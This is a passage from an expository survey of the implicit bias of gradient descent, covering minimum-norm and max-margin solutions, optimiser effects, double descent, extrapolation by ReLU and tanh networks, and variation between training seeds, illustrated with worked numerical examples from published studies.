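The function that gradient descent selects also depends on the starting weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that gradient descent on a linear model reaches the fitting solution closest to where it started. In the three-bit example, each step changes w1 and w2 by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. Weights that start at (0.3, 0, 0) converge to (0.65, 0.35, 0), which computes "x1". If we draw the starting weights at random from a symmetric distribution, the learner computes "x1" half the time and "x2" half the time. This may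 be the simplest example of a random seed determining how a model behaves on inputs that the training data do not decide.

### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different error measure, the logistic loss. With labels y of −1 and 1, each example contributes log(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which is never zero. Once all the examples are on the correct side of the boundary, larger weights always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow forever and never settle on a solution. But the predicted labels depend only on the direction of w. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges whenever some linear boundary separates the classes. After t steps,

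w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example. Its boundary has the largest possible margin, which means that it lies as far as it can from the nearest training point.

The nearest points matter most because the loss is exponential. An example with y w·x = 10 contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−10), while one with y w·x = 20 contributes in proportion to e^(−20), which is about 22,000 times smaller. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient therefore comes from the examples closest to the boundary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this result with the one for squared error, because both select one solution among infinitely many that fit.

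Convergence is extremely slow. The distance from the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it means squaring t, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The loss falls much faster, roughly as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training can keep improving a classifier's predictions long after the classifier has fitted every label.

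If we code each bit in the three-bit example as −1 or 1, the maximum-margin weights are again (1/2, 1/2, 0), and the score on every unseen input is 0. However, the difference between w1 and w2 still never changes during training. If w1 starts out larger by 0.3, the score late in training is about 0.3 on the input 100 and about −0.3 on 010. The direction of w approaches a tie between the two rules, but the classifier computes "x1" however long it is trained. So although the theorem holds for any starting point, the labels on the unseen inputs here depend on the starting point.

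### Other designs prefer other solutions

Whether gradient descent tends toward a small Euclidean norm depends on how the parameters enter the model. Vardi describes a network that still computes only linear functions, but in which the weight on each input is a difference of two squares, u² − v², and every u and v starts at the same value α. When α is very large, gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, as before. When α is close to zero, it tends toward the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is often sparse, with many weights equal to zero.

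Suppose the only training example is the input (2, 1) with label 1, so the weights must satisfy 2w1 + w2 = 1. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.2), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0.5, 0). A small α leads to (0.5, 0) because the error's slope with respect to each u is proportional to that u, so each u grows exponentially, and the u for the first input grows at twice the rate of the other. If both start at 0.001, w1 reaches about 0.5 while w2 is still below 0.001, and training stops because the example fits. The two cases differ only in the size of the starting parameters, with the same set of functions, data and error measure.

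In some models, gradient descent may not choose the function with the smallest norm, whichever norm we use. Suppose we know three entries of a two-by-two table whose rows are (?, 1) and (1, 0). Any ordinary norm is smallest when the missing entry is 0. But if the entry is 100, the second row is almost exactly a hundredth of the first, so the table is close to having rank 1, where one row is a multiple of the other. In 2020 Noam Razin and Nadav Cohen proved that when gradient descent fits the table as a product of several matrices, the missing entry can grow towards infinity as the error shrinks. A small norm and a low rank are both reasonable kinds of simplicity, but here the table gets closer to rank 1 only as its norm grows.

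For networks with nonlinear units, the results are weaker. The best general theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Simple ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no thresholds after the first layer and no connections that skip layers. If gradient descent with very small steps reduces the logistic loss on such a network far enough, the direction of the parameters approaches a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. At a KKT point, the slopes of the objective and the constraints balance, but as Vardi stresses, it need not be the best solution, or even the best in its neighbourhood. The margin is also defined in terms of the parameters, so it is hard to say what kind of function has a large one.

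Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir proved that even for a single ReLU unit trained with squared error, there is no informative function of the weights that gradient descent always minimises among the solutions that fit. When it starts from zero, gradient descent does approximately minimise the norm of the weights, reaching a solution with at most twice the smallest possible norm. It therefore seems unlikely that a single formula describes which solution gradient descent selects in large networks.

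### Step size and choice of optimiser

These theorems mostly assume very small steps, and larger steps also favor flatter minima. Suppose the error near a minimum is hw²/2, where w is the displacement from the minimum and h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and w jumps back and forth across the minimum by increasing amounts. With η = 0.1, gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 20. Vardi reports that in ReLU networks with one input, this preference for flat minima leads to smoother functions.

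But flatness can vary without any change in the function. The model abx, with parameters a and b, computes the target x exactly at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). With the error (ab − 1)²/2, the sharpest curvature is a² + b², which is 2 at the first point and about 100 at the second. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 can settle at the first point but not at the second.

Many modern networks train with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter according to the recent size of its slope. In a linear classifier, Adam favours the solution whose largest weight is smallest. In the three-bit example, this is again (1/2, 1/2, 0). On other data, Adam and gradient descent favour different solutions. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a case where the difference is easy to see.

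The researchers used inputs with two informative coordinates. One class formed a single cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the single cluster. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. With ordinary gradient descent, all the units aligned with the horizontal axis and the boundary was straight. With Adam, the units pointed in three directions and the boundary bent.

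They proved the same result for a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each slope. The horizontal coordinate is the stronger cue, so it dominates the updates of ordinary gradient descent. When updates use only the sign, the weights for the weaker cue change just as fast as those for the stronger one. They also proved that under some conditions the bent boundary makes fewer errors on new data.

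This is good evidence that gradient descent's preference for simple boundaries comes partly from the optimiser, and it shows that the preference can hurt. However, the proofs assume unlimited data and an error measure that nobody uses in practice, so they do not directly compare functions that fit the same finite training set. Adam's preference may also vary. *Watch Your Step* (2026) argues that Adam's bias towards large margins depends on how the step size changes during training.

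### Double descent and the smoothest fit

In the traditional view, a model should have enough parameters to capture the pattern in the data but not enough to fit the noise. As we add parameters, the error on new data should first fall and then rise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied what happens when we keep adding parameters.

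They fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with a weighted sum of N random waves, adjusting only the weights. When several sets of weights fitted the data exactly, they chose the one with the smallest norm, which is also the one gradient descent reaches when the weights start at zero. As they added waves, the test error first fell and then rose, following the traditional curve. At N = 10,000, the model had just enough waves to fit every label, and its predictions were useless. With more waves the error fell again, ending below its lowest value before the peak. They called this pattern double descent.

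A network with one hidden layer behaved similarly. The researchers trained it on 4,000 digits in ten classes, so it had to match 40,000 output values. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or only about 50 hidden units.

The norm of the weights rose and fell with the error, peaking where the model could only just fit the data. In an illustration with ten data points on a line, 40 random ReLU units gave a jagged curve whose weights had a norm of about 695. With 4,000 units, the curve looked smooth and the norm was about 159. A larger model that contains a smaller one can represent every function the smaller one can, so the smallest norm among the functions that fit the data cannot rise as the model grows.

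Belkin and colleagues conclude that the larger models predict better because they contain smoother functions that fit the training data. Belkin's principle of choosing the smoothest fit is based on this reasoning. He calls the principle "a very pure form of the Occam's razor" in *Fit without fear*.

If we measure simplicity by the number of parameters, Occam's razor fails in this experiment. Among the wave models that fit all the labels, the one with the fewest parameters made the worst predictions. Belkin can say that the simplest model predicted best only because he measures simplicity by smoothness. He states this assumption openly, and says that we should expect the model with the smallest norm to predict best if the norm is the right inductive bias.

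A smaller norm may well indicate a better function within one representation, as in the experiment with random waves, but it is an unreliable guide for choosing between representations. The smallest-norm fit to raw MNIST pixels has a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. If we first pass the images through a standard filter that picks out edges and textures, the smallest norm rises to 390, but the test error falls to 0.6%.

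A function can also predict well without being smooth. One method in Belkin's survey averages the labels of nearby training points, with weights that become infinite as the distance to a point goes to zero. The resulting function fits every label, including wrong ones, where it can have narrow spikes. Yet with enough data it predicts about as well as any method can, because the spikes take up very little space.

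Sterkenburg and colleagues mention a 2023 critique of double descent by Alicia Curth and colleagues, who argue that for several of the methods, the second descent disappears if we count the effective number of parameters instead of the raw number. The critique does not cover deep networks, so double descent there still needs an explanation.

### Simple parts first

The smallest-norm result describes where training ends, but the order in which a network learns may matter just as much. In the linear case, we can split the error into independent parts, and each training step multiplies a part by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ depends on the data and differs between parts. With η = 0.5, ten steps shrink a part with λ = 1 to 0.1% of its original size, but a part with λ = 0.01 only to 95%. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters, and for common designs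 the smooth parts of a function have the larger values of λ.

In 2019, Nasim Rahaman and colleagues tested the order in which a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units learns frequencies. The target was a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50, sampled at 200 points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. When they added random noise to the parameters of trained networks, the low frequencies also changed less than the high ones.

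In the same year, Dimitris Kalimeris and colleagues compared networks during training with the best linear classifier for the same task, on tasks that included two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They measured how much of the information that the network's predictions gave about the correct labels was also in the linear classifier's predictions. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for nearly all of it. The network later learned to classify images that the linear classifier got wrong, but it mostly kept what it had learned in the first stage.

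Similar stages appear in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models first learn how often single words and short sequences occur, and only later use more complicated statistics. Riccardo Rende and colleagues made copies of text collections that preserve only the relationships among up to a chosen number of words. They found that a transformer stops improving on relationships among a few words while it is still learning those among many.

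Yedi Zhang, Andrew Saxe and Peter Latham published a theory in December 2025 that may explain why such stages occur in very different network designs. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to pass close to a series of points where the slope of the loss is almost zero. At each point, the network computes something that a smaller network could compute, and then it starts using one more component. In a ReLU network this adds another bend to the function, and in a transformer the new component is another attention head.

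If the simple function a network learns early in training fits all the labels, the network may change little afterwards, because the error is already close to zero. If that function does not fit, training continues and the network becomes complicated enough to fit the data. This would explain why the same networks can predict well when trained on true labels and still memorise random ones. But learning simple functions first does not guarantee that the final function is the simplest that fits. A network may add a complicated correction to its early function even when a different, short rule would have fit all the data.

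### Does SGD just sample from the prior?

According to these results, the preference for simple functions comes from the training procedure. Alternatively, the prior over functions may already account for it, so that almost any search method would show the same preference. A learner that redrew all its parameters at random until the network fit the data would return each consistent function with probability proportional to its prior probability. The question is whether SGD does roughly the same.

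In the three-bit example, if we draw the linear model's weights from a bell curve and keep only those that fit, we get (1/2 + c, 1/2 − c, 0), where c is random and equally likely to be positive or negative. Gradient descent from random starting weights gives exactly the same distribution, because it doesn't change the random initial difference between w1 and w2. The two weights end up equal only if gradient descent starts from exactly zero.

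Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, argues that the optimiser is generally not the source of the bias toward simple functions. His first example builds random formulas from "and", "or" and single variables or their negations until one fits all the training examples, without using gradient descent. For n input bits, each attempt produces a given function with probability at least (1/4)(1/8n)^L, where L, the function's complexity, is the number of connectives in its shortest formula.

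Suppose we want a formula that is right on at least 90% of new inputs. A less accurate formula fits s random examples with a probability below 0.9^s, so the learner is very likely to succeed if 0.9^s is much smaller than (1/8n)^L. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels and a million examples, this holds as long as the true rule needs fewer than about 12,000 connectives. This is a version of the Occam bound in which the weights come from the random construction. It shows that a learner can generalise without an optimiser if the true rule is short enough when written as a formula of this kind.

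Berchenko then claims that for very wide networks, gradient descent and redrawing produce the same distribution of functions. This seems too strong. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues showed in 2019 that the two distributions agree when only the last layer of a wide network is trained, which is essentially the linear case. The distributions generally differ when all the layers are trained.

The most extensive comparison for ordinary networks is "Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost", a 2021 paper by Chris Mingard and colleagues. In a typical experiment, they trained a network on 10,000 MNIST images divided into two classes and recorded its answers on 100 test images. They repeated this many thousands of times from different random starts and counted how often each set of answers appeared. Then they used Gaussian processes to estimate how often randomly drawn weights that fit the training data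 would give the same answers. The two probabilities were strongly correlated over several orders of magnitude, and this also held for other datasets and network designs. The choice of optimiser and batch size had a smaller effect.

This is strong evidence that volume explains much of what SGD does on such tasks. But nobody can draw random networks until one fits 10,000 images, so that side of the comparison is an approximation. The comparison also covers only sets of answers that were common enough to observe, on inputs of the same kind as the training data.

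Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein avoided the approximation in 2024 by using training sets small enough for redrawing to be practical. If each attempt has a one-half chance of getting each label right, fitting 16 labels takes about 65,000 attempts and fitting 100 takes about 10^30. They compared networks found by redrawing with networks trained by SGD, both with zero training error. Making the networks wider improved the predictions of the SGD networks but not those of the redrawn ones, so this benefit came from the optimiser. Making the networks deeper worsened the predictions of both kinds to a similar degree, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

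It is unclear how far results from a handful of images apply to normal training. They contradict the claim that the optimiser never matters, and Adam's bent boundary is further evidence against it. It seems most plausible that the architecture sets a strong general preference, which the optimiser and the starting weights then modify. Their influence may be greatest where the architecture leaves several functions almost equally probable, as with "x1" and "x2".

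### When a short exact solution exists

The strong form of the descriptive claim is that training finds the simplest fitting function. Testing it requires a task with a known solution that is short, exact and representable by the network. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir chose formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a precise rule. One of them, a^n b^n, contains ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and has to predict the next one.

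A short program can do this by counting. It adds 1 for every a, subtracts 1 for every b, and predicts the end of the string when the count reaches zero. An LSTM, a type of network with a built-in memory, can do the same with a few well-chosen weights. In 2024 Lan, Chemla and Katzir built such a network by hand and compared it with trained ones.

Standard training did not find the exact solution. The hand-built network was not at a minimum of the usual training objectives. Adding a penalty on the squares or absolute values of the weights did not change this, although both penalties are supposed to encourage simple solutions. Neither stopping the training early nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, solved the problem. In a 2025 study, Matan Abudy and colleagues started training from perfect networks for several formal languages and found that standard training moved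 them away from the correct solution.

For example, suppose that after each a, the source adds another a with probability 0.7 and otherwise switches to b. In 1,000 training strings, the longest run of a's will be about 20. The exact network gives the b that ends this run a probability of 0.3, which adds −log2 0.3, or 1.7 bits, to its training error. A network that has memorised the longest run can predict that b with certainty and avoid these 1.7 bits. Its training error is then lower than the exact network's, but it is wrong about longer strings.

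Penalties on weight size can cause a different mistake. If a penalty shrinks the amount subtracted for each b from 1 to 0.99, the count is off by only 0.2 after 20 b's, which may not affect any prediction on the training strings. After 100 b's it is off by 1. Under the penalty, 0.99 counts as slightly simpler than 1, although 1 is much shorter to write down.

Minimum description length handles both cases better. To measure the length of a network, Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed for its numerator and denominator, so the weight 99/100 needs more bits than the weight 1. Memorising the longest run shortens the total description only if it adds less than 1.7 bits to the network, which is hardly possible. With this objective, the hand-built network for a^n b^n became an optimum.

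In earlier work, published in 2022, Lan and colleagues used the same kind of objective to search for networks from scratch. The search found small networks for a^n b^n, several more complicated languages and addition. The networks were simple enough that the researchers could prove some of them correct for inputs of any length.

These results are good evidence against the strong form of the descriptive claim. Ordinary training did not find a short exact solution that existed, and the penalties that people usually describe as favouring simplicity did not help. The results do not affect the weaker claim that networks tend towards fairly simple functions, because an approximate counter may still be much simpler than most functions that fit the training strings.

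The new objective's success is less informative about whether the simplest hypothesis is usually right, because the researchers chose languages with short true rules. The method is also hard to scale up. The length of a fraction jumps as the weight changes, so gradient descent has no useful slope to follow. Lan and colleagues instead used an evolutionary search, which changes networks at random and keeps the better ones, but this is practical only for networks far smaller than those in common use.

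## What networks do between and beyond their training points

A network that has memorised the longest run of a's in its training set makes mistakes on longer strings. ReLU networks are useful for studying such failures because they compute functions made of straight pieces, and we can work out how the outermost pieces continue.

### The pieces of a ReLU network

In a network with one input x and one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a straight line on the other. The output is a weighted sum of the units, so its graph is straight except for a kink at each of these points. Two units are enough for |x|, which equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x). With 12 hidden units, the graph has at most 12 kinks and 13 straight pieces. No unit switches on or off beyond the outermost kinks, so the first and last pieces continue indefinitely as straight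 lines.

With more inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on or off at a flat surface instead of a point, and deeper layers add further surfaces. These surfaces divide the input space into regions. Within each region the same units stay on, so the network applies a single linear formula plus a constant. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight path that leaves one never returns to it. A straight path outwards from the origin therefore eventually stays in one region.

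### High confidence and straight lines far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) applied this to classifiers in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A classifier usually computes a score f_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_j). Its confidence is the largest probability. In an outermost region, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the top two scores keeps growing with distance.

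Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores is half the distance from the origin. At a distance of 2, the gap is 1 and the confidence is 73%. At a distance of 20, the gap is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, even if there is no training data nearby. Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, as long as no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same confidence farther from the origin. Networks with bell-shaped units, whose output is close to zero except near one training point, avoid this problem because they give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data.

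Because a ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces, it must eventually become linear along any ray, but this could happen far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it usually happens almost immediately outside the training range. They trained ReLU networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along rays leaving that range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions. They also proved that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope along a ray approaches its final value with an error that shrinks like 1/t, where t is the distance.

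The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions only when the training data covered every direction from the origin. If one input was constant throughout training, or always negative, their predictions were wrong even for linear functions. Xu and colleagues connect this with missing combinations of features, such as a set of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

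### A parabola

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, extended these results to other kinds of unit. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x² for x between −3 and 3, and tested them between −6 and 6. All the networks fitted x² almost exactly within the training range but diverged from it immediately outside.

The slope of x² at 3 is 6. If the last piece of a ReLU network has about this slope, the network computes roughly 6x − 9 from there on. This gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. A network of sigmoid units, which are S-shaped like tanh, instead leveled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because each unit levels off in both directions.

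Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The trained GELU network grew on both sides, although a single GELU unit grows on one side and is flat on the other, because 34 of its units faced one way and 30 faced the other. It gave about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where x² is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and random seeds, 14 grew in both directions. GELU came closest to the parabola between −6 and 6, so the failure farther out is easy to miss in a test that stays near the training range.

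A ReLU network extrapolates |x| much better than x². If the training range includes the corner at 0, the network continues |x| with almost no error, however far from that range it is tested. Formula length does not explain the difference, because |x| and x² are about equally short in a notation with symbols for both. Rocha and colleagues explain it by two conditions. The network must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must include every feature that determines the function's shape. For example, a network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but if the training data include only three of them, it will not produce the other 47.

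### A sine wave

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained a network with five hidden layers of 256 tanh units on one full wave of sin(x), from −π to π, and tested it on the next, from π to 3π. Its average error, as a percentage of the sine's average size, was 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% in the test range. Always answering 0 would have given an error of 100%. Beyond the training range, the network's output continued as a smooth curve that gradually levelled off.

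But the training data do not establish that the wave continues. Consider the polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

Between −π and π, the polynomial never differs from the sine by more than 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If the measurements contain some noise, the data may not be enough to tell the two apart. Aguilar and colleagues prove that with 100 measurements and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, no method can pick the correct function more than about 53% of the time both when it is the sine and when it is the polynomial. This limit also applies to cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training range.

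The measurements in this experiment had no noise, so the two functions were distinguishable in principle, but this made little difference to the network's predictions. When the researchers trained it on the polynomial instead, its predictions missed the next wave of the sine by 154.3%, almost the same as before, and missed the polynomial by 100.5%. The network seems to have continued each function in its own way, and was wrong both times.

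### Which continuation is simplest

In ordinary mathematical notation, the periodic continuation is the simplest. "sin(x)" takes a few symbols, the polynomial takes many, and a curve that follows the sine for one wave and then levels off takes more than "sin(x)" because we also have to say where the sine stops.

The ranking by simplicity is different if we describe functions by the units of a tanh network. Every tanh unit levels off for large inputs, so any finite sum of them does too. No such network can compute a wave that continues forever, and additional waves generally require additional bends. If nothing more is added, the function levels off, whereas a ReLU network's function continues in a straight line. The network's continuation may therefore be very simple in its own description language, but this helps little when the true function is simple in a different one.

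The researchers then described the input differently. They gave an identical network sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x, and the error on the next wave fell from 155.9% to 0.3%. The network now only had to copy its first input to match the target. Just as importantly, the new inputs place every x on a circle, and one full wave covers the whole circle. A test input such as 2π becomes the same point as the training input 0, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

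This second effect may matter more than having a short formula. Aguilar and colleagues also trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2, and tested them for x between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line with slope 2. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of only 3.2%. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, only slightly better than its 85.1% without them. Taking logarithms made the target simple but left the test inputs outside the training range.

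The better inputs came from Aguilar and colleagues' knowledge that the function was periodic, not from the data. If the polynomial had been the true function, the same predictions would have been wrong by 99.8%. Earlier training can also supply such an assumption, which may be right or wrong. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many time series, continued the sine from the plain data with an error of 8.9%. When given data from the polynomial, it still forecast a sine wave.

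### Drift towards a constant

For images, researchers have found a pattern that looks quite unlike a line running off to infinity. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, report that predictions often approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the best answer the network could give without looking at the input at all:

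f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here y_i are the N training labels and L is the error measure. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, f* gives each class a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets of images and text, using three error measures. They then tested the networks on shifted data, such as noisy photographs or sketches of familiar objects, and measured the shift by training a small separate model to tell the new inputs from the original ones. The more easily this model could tell them apart, the closer the networks' predictions tended to be to f*. Some of the networks also output an estimate of their own uncertainty, which grew on unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence against the explanation that unfamiliar inputs simply make all the outputs smaller.

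In their explanation, each layer multiplies its incoming signal φ by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. After training, W mostly passes on signals in the few directions that the training inputs use. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that point partly in other directions, so Wφ is smaller. If each of five layers passes on 70% of the usual signal, only 17% remains, and the fixed vectors mostly determine the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the output was indeed close to f*.

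This seems to contradict Hein and colleagues, who predict near certainty far from the data. Rocha and colleagues suggest that the results apply to different settings. Kang's networks have high-dimensional inputs and often contain normalisation layers that keep signals within bounds, whereas the parabola experiment used one input and no normalisation. They add that softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit, but this does not seem to resolve the contradiction, because the 100% confidence that Hein and colleagues predict is within that limit.

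The meaning of "far" probably matters more. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by ever larger numbers, but pixel values have a maximum, so their theorem does not directly apply to images. A noisy photograph can be unfamiliar without having large pixel values. Suppose that in some unfamiliar direction the gap between two classes' scores grows by only 0.01 per unit of distance. At a distance of 1 the confidence is about 50%, as Kang and colleagues would expect for two equally common classes. At a distance of 1,000 it is 99.995%, so the same network can show both patterns.

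The drift is a tendency with known exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise images but could still find similar ones that the networks classified with high confidence. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

Designers can make use of a network's drift towards average predictions where it occurs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so a network that drifts towards the averages will decline. The network declined more often as the images became noisier, while an ordinary classifier never declined.

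The network computes a complicated function near the training data, which a constant would not fit. Away from the data, the function drifts toward a constant. This seems to follow from how signals pass through the network's layers, though it might look like Occam's razor because a constant is simple by almost any measure.

### Boundaries between training points

Between training points, unlike beyond them, the data constrain the function from several sides. A ReLU network fills the gaps with straight lines. For example, a line that meets the curve x² at x = 1 and x = 2 gives 2.5 at x = 1.5, where the correct value is 2.25. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² with a network of 12 hidden units and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The number of kinks rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the kinks moved to better places. More data from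 the same range would not have improved the straight lines beyond it.

For images, it is less clear what counts as a gap, because test images lie outside the convex hull of the training set. Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Deep Learning Generalization, Extrapolation, and Over-parameterization*, found that this remains true inside a trained network, even at a layer that describes each image with only 64 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that such numbers do not vary independently. He compressed the activity of a 128-unit layer into eight numbers or fewer with little loss of accuracy, and most test images then fell inside the hull. Whether an image was inside the hull mattered less than how close it was to training images, so closeness seems the more useful notion of "between".

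Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues mapped the boundaries in such regions in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They picked three CIFAR-10 images at random and took the plane that passes through them in the space of all possible images. Most points on the plane are blends of the three. They recorded the label a network gave at 2,500 points on the plane and repeated this for 500 sets of three images. They then calculated how often two networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, gave a point the same label. The table shows the results for training with SGD.

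| Network | Same label at points on the planes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.74% | 95.30% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.92% | 93.13% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.49% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 82.04% |

Networks agree often on the blends, given that there are ten classes, but less often than on real images. Two ResNet-18 networks agree on about 84% of the blends. Each is wrong on 4.7% of the test images, so they must agree on at least 90.6% of those.

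Convolutional networks of several types had similar boundaries, while networks of other designs differed from them and from each other. On a plane through images of an airplane, a frog and a bird, the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer consistently labelled one area "automobile", but the convolutional networks did not. Fully connected networks produced more fragmented regions. If all these networks were finding the simplest boundary by some common standard, we would expect their boundaries to be more alike.

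Wider networks gave more reproducible boundaries. Somepalli and colleagues also trained ResNets of different widths on data with 20% wrong labels. At the width where the network could only just fit the training set, the planes were divided into many small regions that changed from one run to the next. In much wider networks, the boundaries were smooth and stable again. This fits the explanation of double descent in terms of smoother functions, and it adds evidence from deep networks, for which there had been less.

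### Equal scores and different answers

Differences between training runs become much larger for inputs that the training distribution rarely or never produces. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared their pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

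On held-out examples from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that expose a crude rule of answering "follows" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The rule fails, for instance, on "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped in this way, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Some copies apparently always followed the crude rule, while others took some account of word order.

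This is underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, because the usual test score does not show which kind of model the training produced. Models with equal scores can compute different functions even within the training distribution. *Anti-Distillation* (2020) gives the example of two medical models that have the same average accuracy but predict different diseases for the same symptoms.

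Some of the variation in test error between training runs comes from the chance selection of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on 1,000 copies of the smaller version of BERT, trained to recognise paraphrases. Their test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of test examples was 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of that variation reflected real differences between the networks. The selection of test examples is very unlikely to explain a range from 0% to 66.2%.

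### What variation between seeds implies

If training always found the simplest function consistent with the data, by some fixed measure, and there was only one such function, then networks trained on the same data with different random seeds would all learn the same function. The same holds if we allow some training errors and minimise total description length instead. The 100 copies of BERT had the same data and learned different functions, so at least one of these assumptions is false for them.

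One reply is that several functions may tie for simplest. The linear model of the three-bit example learned "x1" from half of its random starts and "x2" from the other half, and the two rules are equally short. McCoy and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an artificial training set also fitted two rules. The researchers trained 100 copies each of six types of network. Some types chose the same rule every time, while in others some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other.

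*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the BERT copies that follow the word-overlap rule and those that use grammar lie in separate low-error basins of parameter space. We would see this if the two solutions were equally simple, but solutions in separate basins need not be. An exact tie in simplicity between a rule about shared words and a rule about grammar would be a remarkable coincidence. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the network's bias is too weak to choose between many equally attractive solutions, and that stronger biases may be necessary to reduce the variation.

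The other reply is that the bias is a probability distribution that favours simple functions but does not always select the simplest. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) treats training as a random draw from a space of functions. This reply also fits Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD produces functions roughly in proportion to their prior probability. Suppose two functions fit the data, with complexities K of 20 and 22 bits, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K). The simpler one is four times as likely, so about 80% of runs will produce it and 20% the other. Both are very simple compared with most functions that fit.

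This reply seems the better of the two because it needs no coincidences and researchers can test it by counting how often each function appears. But accepting it means giving up the claim that training finds the simplest function, and it makes simplicity less useful for predicting what any particular network will do. If one function is four times as likely as the other, someone who trains five networks still has about a one-in-three chance of never seeing the less common one.

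## When the simplest cue that fits is the wrong one

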